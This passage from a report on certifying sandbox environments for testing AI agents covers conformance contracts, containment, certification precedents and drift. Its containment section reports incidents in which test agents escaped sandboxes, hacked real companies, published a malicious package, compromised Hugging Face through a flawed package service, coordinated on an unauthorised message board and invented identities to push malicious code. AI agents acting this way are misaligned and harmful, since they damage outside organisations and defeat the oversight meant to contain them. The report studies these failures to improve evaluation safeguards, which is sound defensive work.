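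Other clauses could cover known clues without involving a model. For example, a contract could state that names follow production's naming patterns, that file dates span at least three years, and that no address contains the word "sandbox". A provider can check these clauses once, and the result applies to every agent. The clauses are worth having even though a capable agent may find a clue that nobody listed.

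Critique refinement adapts the environment to each model using that model's own feedback, so two models face different tests, and a difference in their scores may come from the tests. The method also lets a model influence its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of collusion, but an evaluator could reduce the risk by using a different model as the critic.

### Declared differences that reveal the test

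Under Bellibatlu and colleagues' rule, a simplification is benign only if the agent can read about it. But if the agent can read in a contract's list of declared differences that "sandbox buckets hold at most 1,000 files", it can tell that it isn't in production.

Telling the agent about a difference can also change what the test measures. When Singh and colleagues reran their altered tasks with the change stated in the instructions, the test no longer measured whether an agent could discover the problem for itself. On one set of tasks, stating the change recovered an average of about 72% of the success that the seven models had lost when it was hidden.

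The contract could disclose differences from production only to evaluators and deployers. This works well when the differences don't affect what the agent should do. For example, a bucket might disappear from listings after one second instead of a minute, in a task that never depends on the listing. It works badly when the agent acts on a false reply, as with the repeated drug orders in MedAgentBench. An evaluator who hasn't told the agent about the difference can't treat a second order as evidence of carelessness. Unless the provider fixes such a difference, the evaluator should exclude the affected behaviour from the score.

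A tool's documentation can disclose some limits without mentioning a test. For example, it could list a limit of 1,000 files per bucket for this account, which is true and reads like an ordinary quota. The deployer would learn separately, from the contract, that production has no such limit.

Where neither approach works, the evaluator could run the test with and without the disclosure. If the agent asks for approval equally often in both cases, the disclosure probably matters little for that behaviour. If it asks more often after reading about the sandbox, that is evidence that its caution depends on where it thinks it is.

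Disclosing the contract only to people also means keeping it out of the agent's reach. An agent with web access could look up a public contract during the test, and a later model could learn the sandbox's names and quirks from its training data. A provider could publish the clauses and keep the identifying details in an annex for evaluators and deployers, but outsiders would then be less able to check the provider's claims.

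## Containment and its conflict with realism

Containment is the guarantee that an agent's actions in a test don't affect anyone outside the environment. An agent's actions in production affect customers, colleagues and other companies, so containment makes a sandbox differ from production. A provider can try to remove almost any other difference, but this one has to remain.

Containment limits an agent's effects on everyone else, so in principle it need not make the responses that reach the agent less realistic. For example, the sandbox can report an email as sent without delivering it. The conflict arises because later responses often depend on the outside world. A real recipient might have replied, so the provider has to invent a reply or accept that none will come.

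| Connection | Usual substitute | What the test loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | The sandbox blocks outbound traffic, or sends it through a proxy that allows only listed addresses. | Anything the agent would look up or download elsewhere | A listed address gives access to more than the provider intended. |
| Credentials | Keys and passwords work only inside the sandbox. | Whatever the real credentials would open | The agent finds working credentials somewhere else. |
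| Package registries, the public sites that supply software | An internal service supplies copies. | Packages that nobody copied | The service has its own internet connection, or many sandboxes share it. |
| Outside vendors | The sandbox uses recorded replies, an imitation or a vendor's test account. | Unrecorded replies and partial failures | One setting still points to the live vendor. |

FDE-Bench combines several of these measures. It sends the agent's downloads through a logging proxy, puts each trial on its own internal network, and checks the isolation with live probes. Ding and colleagues designed this to prevent accidental and opportunistic access, not to stop a determined attacker. A containment clause also has to cover the grader, because the grader builds and runs files that the agent wrote.

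The substitutes reduce realism only a little if the production environment is also closed. An agent that will work in a company network without internet access can be tested realistically in a sandbox without it. Tests of hacking ability lose more realism. Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that such tests lose fidelity without internet access because real attackers use the internet. Developers also switch off safeguards in these tests to measure the most a model can do, so containment depends heavily on the sandbox's boundary.

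### A boundary left open

Some of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in Irregular's environment that reached three real organisations. Anthropic told the agent in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a working connection. The earliest incidents date from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own.

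In four of the six runs, the agent broke into a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, an agent published a malicious package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and was run by 15 real systems.

These agents had mistaken production for a test. Realistic tests contain realistic-looking companies, so finding one did not clearly signal that anything had gone wrong. Making a sandbox more like production makes it harder for an agent to notice that it has left. Claude Mythos 5 considered that publishing its package might be a real attack, then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. A newer research model and Claude Opus 4.7 both recognised that their targets were real, but the research model stopped and Opus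 4.7 carried on. Anthropic cautions that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

Other developers' models also got out through Irregular's environments. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target (OpenAI, 2026). In a statement that Willison reproduces on his weblog, Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving its model internet access. According to a source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed another company's internal systems.

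Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during tests in May. Irregular told all the affected developers about two months later, in late July, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*. Google confirmed the case only in September, after a press report. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google's reason for waiting was that the companies had suffered no harm and the model had stopped each time it identified the systems as real.

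Responsibility was split between Irregular, which built the environment and chose the fictional names, and Anthropic, which wrote the prompt that ruled out internet access. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and says that both could have examined transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Irregular says that access was "unintentionally made available" and plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers. Both accounts suggest that the companies lacked a shared, checked statement of what the network allowed, which a containment clause would supply.

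The accounts also differ on how many evaluation scenarios were involved. Irregular traces the issue to one, but Anthropic describes three. If all three had the same open connection, repairing one would leave two exposed. Irregular says it has resolved all known issues, but its post gives outsiders little to check. A critic quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

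### A boundary that failed

OpenAI's sandboxes were supposed to keep agents off the public internet, and an internal service supplied the software packages they needed. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI had tested and validated this sandbox. But the package service had its own internet connection and contained vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. Agents used these vulnerabilities to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their test tasks.

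OpenAI ran the models, the sandbox, the package service and the monitoring, although another company, JFrog, had written the package software. Staff did not share what they knew effectively, even though one might expect this to be easier within a single organisation than between a developer and an outside provider. An internal team saw agents using the internet in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not understand the significance of what had been happening. On 27 June, an alert led other staff to link suspicious activity to a running evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

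The service failed on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day and repaired it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first unintended internet access and eleven days after the second, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their independent analysis does not cover the earlier warnings.

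The closed boundary contributed to the first attempts to get out. On 8 May, in an ordinary training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that the sandbox prevented it from opening. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get round the block and failed. In the later security test, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. A provider that removes a connection should therefore check that each task can still be solved. Lacoste and colleagues' scripted solutions would check this for the tasks they cover.

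### Live access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute set up its July tests differently. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute gave agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and disabled the developers' misuse filters. The sandbox protected the institute's own systems, as intended. Only the agents' instructions limited what they should attack, and these did not say how they could use the internet.

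The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which covered seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July. General security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, and the institute contained the incident within about an hour.

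Live internet access can also compromise the test. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. A provider can reset its own machines between runs, but not what agents leave on the internet. These runs were therefore not independent, and a comparison of the models could partly reflect the order in which they ran.

### Clauses and checks

Each of these clauses needs a check before the run and another while it is under way.

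| Clause | Before the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| The environment denies all outbound traffic except to listed addresses. | The evaluator compares the list with the network's actual rules. | A proxy refuses and records every other request. |
| No credential works outside the environment. | The provider tries each one on the live service and confirms that it fails. | The live service raises an alert if anyone uses one. |
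| The agent's machine has no other route out. | A probe on that machine, with the agent's permissions, tries to contact an outside server that the provider owns. | The probe repeats at intervals. |
| Logs are stored outside the environment. | The evaluator confirms that a test entry arrives and that the agent's account cannot change it. | A program reads the log and treats any gap as an alarm. |
| A named party can stop the run. | That party stops a practice run. | The run pauses if the party does not answer an alert in time. |

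If a check fails, the run should not start. *AlphaDiana* has a setting that stops a run when the software cannot set up its isolated sandboxes. OpenAI has since adopted a time limit for the last clause. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The probe would very probably have caught the open connection in Irregular's environment before the first run. Only a few agents used the connection, but it was there for any probe to find. Reading transcripts is much less efficient. If an evaluator had read a random 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts, the chance of including at least one of the six bad runs would have been

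$$1-0.99^6\approx 6\%.$$

To have a 95% chance, the evaluator would have had to read about 39% of the transcripts, or some 55,000. But the probe needs a clause that states the expected result, because Irregular considers controlled internet access necessary for some tests, and its engineers might have taken a successful connection as normal.

Finding any real company with the same name would also have helped. Irregular looked for one when it designed the test, but missed a little-known website. It now proposes to repeat the check before each run, since somebody can register a matching address at any time.

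At OpenAI, the same probe would probably have found nothing, because the network controls refused an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet and the way out required flaws that no one had yet discovered. The clause about stopping the run would have been more likely to help. If the alert on 27 June had triggered an automatic pause, OpenAI would have had two weeks to investigate before agents entered Hugging Face. Even that might not have been enough, because agents found a new way out within days of the July repairs.

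OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these evaluations. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident.

In the UK institute's tests, a probe would have confirmed only that internet access worked as planned. A policy of denying access by default would have helped earlier, because someone would have had to justify the exception. The institute has now adopted this policy and is adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. It is also introducing checks that tasks can be solved as intended, because faulty prompts had led some agents to believe this was impossible.

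The contract should also specify how the developer and provider divide the work. The provider could guarantee the network rules, the developer could run its own probe before its model starts, and either could be allowed to stop the run. After the incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, isolation, credential handling, monitoring, stop conditions and notification with outside testers.

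### What the clauses cannot guarantee

A probe tests only the routes its author thought of, and a capable agent may look for others. The 3/*n* rule does not help here, because an agent trying to get out will keep choosing calls that might work.

A larger test programme is also more likely to produce at least one rare failure. Irregular says that its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At exactly that rate, 3,000 independent runs would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one incident. The risk is greater when agents share discoveries, because one agent's success can help the others succeed. At OpenAI, agents shared discoveries through the package service, which connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that email, Slack and shared documents could connect deployed agents in the same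 way. A provider that includes such services for realism should give each trial its own copy.

Monitoring also has limits, especially in security tests. An agent that is supposed to attack simulated machines produces suspicious logs even when it stays within bounds, and Irregular's incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a run. Keeping the logs outside the environment protects them, but someone still has to recognise when an attack is aimed at a real target.

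Restoring the safeguards reduces the risk but changes what the test measures. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. An evaluator could therefore test maximum ability in a sealed environment with few shared services, and test ordinary behaviour with the safeguards on and more realistic connections.

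A containment clause should also list the models for which someone last judged the boundary adequate. The UK institute had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The contract's expiry rule should therefore require a new review when a more capable agent arrives, even if the sandbox has not changed.

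## Who could certify an environment, and for what

A deployer who did not build the sandbox has to rely on someone else's assurance that it meets its contract. Other industries provide such assurance in four main ways, which differ in who does the checking, what they can see and who pays them. The table applies each to the sandbox for deleting storage buckets.

| Form | What happens | What it adds | What it leaves untouched |
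|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's declaration | The provider signs a statement that release 4.2 meets every clause. | A fixed claim, and a named party to hold to it | The provider still gains by leaving out awkward facts. |
| Public test | The provider publishes its probes, and anyone with an account can rerun them. | Outsiders can catch a false claim. | The provider knows every probe in advance and may fix only what they reveal. |
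| Third-party attestation | An independent assessor runs probes, reads the code and signs a report. | Someone outside the company sees the source code and private logs. | The provider usually chooses and pays the assessor, who would like to be hired again. |
| Accreditation of the assessor | A separate body checks the assessor's competence, methods and independence. | Some protection against incompetent or sham assessors | The provider still pays, and the accrediting body does not repeat the tests. |

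An assessor's accreditation is not evidence about any particular sandbox, and it doesn't stop a provider from hiring several assessors and publishing only the best report. Suppose each accredited assessor independently has an 80% chance of finding a certain defect. A provider that hires one assessor has a 20% chance of getting a report that misses the defect, while a provider that hires three has a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of getting at least one. Requiring assessors to register each assessment before they start, and to publish the result, would remove most of this advantage.

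### Certified Kubernetes and its AI programme

The closest working precedent in cloud software is Certified Kubernetes, run by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the non-profit that oversees Kubernetes. The certificate means that a vendor's version of Kubernetes supports the required programming interfaces, according to CNCF's *Certified Kubernetes Software Conformance*. To get one, a vendor runs a public test suite on its own cluster and submits the logs. Software checks the submission before CNCF reviews it, according to CNCF's *k8s-conformance*. Although the evidence comes from the vendor, any customer can run the same suite and expose a false claim. The scheme began with 10 members and now has more than 100, according to TechTarget's *CNCF Kubernetes AI program faces scrutiny from IT analysts*.

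According to an interview published by Kubernetes (2023), its conformance suite sets only the minimum features every cluster must support, and an endpoint has to be generally available to qualify. Optional behaviour can differ between certified clusters. For example, Kubernetes will store an operator's rule that stops one program from contacting another, but the rule has no effect unless the cluster's network software enforces it. Amazon's managed Kubernetes was certified in 2018, but Amazon's own network software for it began to enforce such rules only in 2023. An agent tested on a cluster without enforcement could reach a database that it would be blocked from reaching in production.

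CNCF released a similar certificate for running AI workloads in November 2025. Kuo (2025), in *Published*, wrote for the programme that certificates in its first year would depend on a completed self-assessment questionnaire. By March 2026 the programme had grown from 18 platforms to 31 (CNCF, 2026). In that announcement, CNCF's chief technology officer credited the latest updates with "rigorous, automated verification", but the move from self-assessment to automated testing was still planned for later that year. CNCF was still using self-assessment in September, when the cloud platform Cozystack (2026) announced that CNCF had accepted its self-assessment against all twelve requirements.

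Readers can easily mistake such a badge for a test result. InfoQ's *CNCF Launches Certified Kubernetes AI Conformance Program to Standardise Workloads* reports that vendors "must pass a rigorous test suite". The error may have arisen because the programme was modelled on one that does have a test suite.

The AI programme now also covers platforms that run agents. CNCF describes sandboxes in which agents can work "without the chance of escaping their assigned limits". Neither a questionnaire nor any finite set of tests could support that claim. For example, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a sandbox that OpenAI had tested.

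Neither certificate covers the software that runs on the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Announcing the Workload Conformance Working Group* (2026), operators still check each application by hand before maintenance or an upgrade, and a new group is writing a standard for how applications should behave. A benchmark such as SREGym could therefore run on a certified cluster and still have an unrealistic application, an empty database and poorly simulated faults.

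### Simulators for flying, defence and driving

The qualification of flight simulators comes closer to what a deployer of agents would want, because it rests on comparisons with the real aircraft. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the rules in Part 60 of its regulations. The simulator's operator flies a prescribed set of manoeuvres and compares the results with data from the aircraft, mostly recorded in flight tests. Each manoeuvre has set tolerances. In a normal climb, the simulator's airspeed must be within 3 knots of the aircraft's, and its rate of climb within 5% or 100 feet a minute. Pilots also fly the simulator and judge how it handles.

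The FAA then issues a statement of qualification, which lists the simulator's configuration and the training tasks it is suitable for. The operator must repeat the objective tests every year, and the FAA carries out its own periodic evaluations. In 2016 the FAA added standards for full stalls and other extreme conditions. The older standards did not adequately check simulators in those conditions, so pilots could have learned the wrong response to a stall in a simulator that had passed every test.

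The US Department of Defense divides the work differently. Its Instruction 5000.61 defines verification as checking that a simulation matches its developer's description and specifications, so verification corresponds to conformance. Validation measures how accurately the simulation represents the real world for its intended uses, which covers fidelity and part of representativeness. Accreditation here means the official decision that the simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose, not the accreditation of an assessor.

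Under this scheme, an organisation could accept the bucket sandbox for choosing between two agents but reject it for deciding whether either agent may delete buckets unattended. The organisation that will use the results normally makes this decision, and it has a strong reason to get it right. A general seal of approval would not distinguish between uses, and it would take the decision away from the organisation relying on the results.

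The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, let manufacturers use simulated driving as evidence if they can show that the simulation is credible. Authorities consider what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. The assessment covers the people and procedures behind a simulation as well as its output. Assessing agent test environments this way would help too, since Irregular's open internet connection went unnoticed partly because two companies had misunderstood each other.

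### What software services lack

These schemes depend on conditions that cloud software often doesn't meet. An aircraft's aerodynamics stay the same from one annual check to the next, and a manufacturer that modifies the design has to go through a regulator. A cloud company can change a storage service at any time without telling the providers that imitate it.

An aircraft's behavior also varies smoothly over most of its normal range. A simulator that matches the aircraft at 200 and 250 knots is probably close at 225, so a few hundred tests can support a claim about many conditions between them. A storage service's behavior can change abruptly. Deleting an empty bucket succeeds, but deleting one that contains a single file returns an error. A reply also can't be within 5% of an error code, and a correct reply in one state is weak evidence that the reply in the next will be correct.

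Reference data are also harder to get for a cloud service than for an aircraft. An aircraft manufacturer records how its aircraft flies, and every airline that flies the type can train on simulators built from the same data. An outside provider can measure a cloud service only through the calls available to ordinary customers, which do not reveal the service's internal state or let the provider trigger a rare regional outage. Each deployer also configures its account differently, so an environment that matches one account may not match another.

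The test subjects also differ. Human pilots change slowly, and after simulator training they fly the aircraft under supervision. Agents change every few months, and some try to get around a task in ways no test designer expected.

A provider can send a sandbox thousands of probes an hour at little cost, reset it to nearly the same starting state each time, and compare its replies character by character. Certifying how a sandbox answers common single calls could therefore be easier than qualifying a flight simulator. Its behavior in rare states and over long runs, and its effect on an agent's success, are hard to certify.

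### Proposals for AI agents

The most detailed proposal for agents is *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft sponsored by the benchmarking non-profit MLCommons. A profile is a standard record for one agent in one institution, such as a bank. It contains the claim that the agent works reliably with a stated degree of autonomy, in a stated setting, with certain permitted actions and controls.

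There are three levels of evidence. At the lowest level, the bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running anything. At the second, the bank tests the agent, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the same tests. Both the bank and the assessor test the agent in the bank's own environment. A separate label marks agents that an accredited assessor has also run in a shared reference environment with hidden scenarios that change over time.

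Hsu and colleagues keep this label separate because the two environments serve different purposes. The bank's own environment is closer to the conditions the agent will work in, but its results are hard to compare with another bank's. The shared environment allows that comparison but differs from production, and the draft states that a result there adds no assurance about production behaviour.

Each result therefore needs a statement of how closely the test matched the deployment, covering tools, data, policies, permissions, response times, failure conditions, the population covered and any known differences. This is close to what a deployer needs, but the draft's passage on fidelity sets no tolerances and prescribes no method of measurement, so two banks could mean different things by a "close match". It also leaves the environment itself uncertified, since the profile belongs to the agent.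 A conformance contract with published probe results could supply the missing measurements.

The EU's planned regulatory sandboxes are supervised programmes in which a company and a public authority test an AI system together, and the authority then writes an exit report. Every member state must have one by August 2027. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) derives 11 requirements for the technical infrastructure, including records that nobody can secretly alter, a common format for results, and the ability to run entirely on the company's own systems. None requires the test conditions to resemble production, but such records would still be useful to anyone certifying an environment. The configurator's first pilot used only the parts that combine and report results.

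Hsu and colleagues list the priorities of the AI Agent Standards Initiative at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as security evaluations, agent identity and interoperability. Environment fidelity is not among these priorities, but security evaluations need test environments, so future guidance might cover them.

Recent law is mainly about evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of evaluators. As the article describes them, neither law certifies the environments that evaluators use. A group of experts was due to advise in November on whether to set standards for an adequate audit, which could be a way to introduce requirements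 for environments. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House that month also refers to an independent auditor or evaluator. An evaluator could satisfy both laws and the accord while testing agents in the faulty bucket mock.

### A certificate for the bucket sandbox

The certificate below is an illustration with invented figures. It records the source of each entry, as Hsu and colleagues do for profiles, because different parties can vouch for different facts.

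| Entry | Content | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Choosing between agents that remove unused buckets from a company's test accounts while staff supervise. It does not cover deletion without supervision. | Provider and assessor |
| Versions | Sandbox release 4.2, compared with the live service on 1 September 2026 | Assessor |
| Clauses tested | Of 60 clauses, 48 held in every probe, none failed, and 12 (20%) were untestable. Nine of those 12 concern simultaneous calls. | Assessor |
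| Strength of the checks | The checks caught 31 of 40 faults that an outsider wrote after the provider had frozen the checks. | Assessor |
| Fidelity sample | One call from each of 600 recorded runs by agents A and B, replayed in both systems. Six replies differed, or 1%, with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 2.2%. | Assessor |
| Paired production results | Agent A succeeded in 84 of 100 tasks in the sandbox and in 74 of the same tasks in production. There are no results for other agents. | One deployer, unaudited |
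| Containment | The sandbox refused every test connection to the outside. The last review of its boundary considered agents A and B. | Assessor |
| Declared differences | Buckets hold at most 1,000 files. Deleted buckets leave listings within one second, compared with up to a minute in production. | Provider |
| Expiry | 30 November 2026, or earlier after certain changes | Assessor |

A deployer can use the entries separately. Nobody could test most of the clauses on simultaneous calls, which matters to a company that plans to run several agents at once. A company that wants to use agent C has evidence that the tools mostly answer correctly, but none about how C's score carries over to deployment. The fidelity sample also may not represent C's calls.

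The paired results also need a margin of error. Suppose *b* = 14 tasks succeeded only in the sandbox and *c* = 4 only in production. With *n* = 100 pairs, the gap and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\ \pm\ \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}\;=\;10\%\ \pm\ 8\%.$$

The sandbox therefore overstates agent A's success by between 2 and 18 percentage points. A certificate that gave only the 84% or only the 1% mismatch rate would hide this.

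Hsu and colleagues allow an overall grade but set it to the lowest level reached on any part of the profile, so strong evidence in one area cannot make up for weak evidence in another. Under that rule, this certificate would rank as a provider's declaration, because only the provider vouches for the declared differences. The rule is harsh but safer than an average, which could give a middling grade to a sandbox with perfect schemas and no containment.

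### Drift and retesting

A certificate describes two systems as they were on the day somebody compared them. If changes that invalidate it arrive at random, on average once a year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e<sup>−*t*</sup>, which is 78% after 90 days. To keep that chance above 95%, the certificate would have to expire after about 19 days.

Frequent comparisons can justify a longer certification period. The provider could send a few dozen calls to both systems every day and suspend the certificate if any reply differed unexpectedly. If these calls would reveal 80% of the changes that matter, undetected changes would occur once every five years on average, and the chance of none in the first 90 days would be about 95%. The daily calls would miss changes to anything they don't exercise, so the full comparison would still be necessary periodically.

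The sample contract earlier in the report lapses as soon as either system changes. Taken literally, that would make it useless for a cloud service that changes every week. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void a profile, changes that require partial retesting, and changes that have no effect. The same distinction would work for an environment:

| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The provider rewrites the sandbox's storage code. | The certificate lapses, and the assessor repeats all the tests. |
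| The cloud company changes an error code. | The assessor repeats the error clauses and the fidelity sample. |
| A daily comparison fails. | The provider suspends the affected clauses until it finds the cause. |
| An evaluator wants to test a new agent. | The clauses stand, but the fidelity sample and paired results may not apply. |
| A more capable agent arrives. | The provider reviews containment before any run. |
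| A deployer wants agents to delete buckets without supervision. | The certificate does not cover this use. |
| The provider corrects a spelling mistake in an internal manual. | Nothing changes. |

A provider may be slow to report a change that would make it lose its certificate. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a profile expire after a set number of days unless someone reasserts or revalidates it. This suits cloud services, because their changes may not be visible from outside.

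Hsu and colleagues propose that profiles for agents built on a shared platform become void if the platform's own profile does. Published agent scores need a similar link to the sandbox certificates they relied on, which each score could cite. If an assessor later found that release 4.2 lets agents delete non-empty buckets, readers could identify every affected score, and evaluators could regrade the runs that reached the defect.

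### Secret probes and tuned environments

Providers can tune an environment to its tests, just as developers can tune an agent. If the provider has seen 300 probes and fixed every fault they revealed, 300 clean results are weak evidence about other calls, and the 3/*n* rule no longer applies.

An assessor can check for tuning by keeping some probes secret. Suppose the assessor draws 400 probes in the same way, publishes 300 and keeps 100 secret. If the sandbox passes all the public probes but fails 8 of the secret ones, 8% is the better estimate of its failure rate, and the difference suggests the provider fixed only what it knew about. Each secret probe should test a clause in the contract, so that the provider can't fail on a requirement it never accepted.

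The provider runs the sandbox and can read its logs, so a probe stops being secret the first time the assessor uses it. The assessor therefore has to keep writing new probes, and can move the old ones to the public set. To show that nobody swapped the probes after seeing the results, the assessor can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret set before testing. Hsu and colleagues recommend this for confidential test inputs.

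A dishonest provider could also recognise the assessor and give it better service. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. To avoid being recognised, a sandbox's assessor could use an ordinary customer's account and spread its probes among an agent's usual calls. It could also replay calls from evaluators' past runs and check that the replies match those the evaluators received.

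### The case against certification

The most serious objection is that certificates would give people unwarranted confidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to ensure that we can learn much from evaluation results beyond the tested setting. A certificate would not solve this problem and could make people forget it. "Tested in an environment certified for choosing between supervised agents" can quickly become "tested in a certified environment", and then "certified agent". The misreading of the Kubernetes AI programme shows that even a specialist publication can drop the qualification at the first step.

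Certification is also expensive because it has to be repeated. Suppose an assessment costs $40,000 and the certificate is valid for 90 days. A provider pays about $160,000 a year for each certified environment. A provider with 400 customers can recover that by charging each of them $400, but one with eight customers has to charge each $20,000. A university group that releases a free benchmark has no customers to charge. If deployers insisted on certificates, some of the best environments might disappear, including ones whose code anyone can inspect.

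Large companies would have other advantages. A cloud company can build an imitation of its own service from the source code, while competitors have to work from documentation and test calls. The company is also best placed to confirm how the live service behaves, so rivals might depend on it for their certificates. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, warned in a paper of "regulatory moats" and of companies gaining undue influence over the people who assess them. The paper concerns audits of AI developers, but both risks also apply to certifying environments.

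A supplier's influence over a standard can matter even when the supplier does nothing improper. At the launch of the Kubernetes AI programme, analysts asked how the programme would deal with Nvidia's dominance in AI chips. TechTarget notes that one of the first mandatory requirements was support for a feature to which Nvidia had contributed. Nvidia's expertise may well have improved the feature, but if the largest suppliers write most of the clauses, the contract will tend to cover what their products already do.

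Independent assessors can still depend on the companies they assess for payment. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, pointed out to Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. Deployers could pay for assessments jointly instead, though each would be tempted to let the others pay. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper on regulatory moats, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. Certifying an environment would at least require somebody with the power to withdraw a certificate and the duty to tell everyone who had relied on it.

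Providers can get part of the benefit of certification without a certificate by publishing the contract, the probes and the results, including the untestable clauses, with no pass mark or badge. Deployers who can open an account could then rerun the tests that matter to them. This is a sensible place to start because it costs little and small providers can do it. But deployers can't rerun secret probes, inspect private network rules or repeat another company's production trial, so paying an outside assessor makes most sense for those entries.
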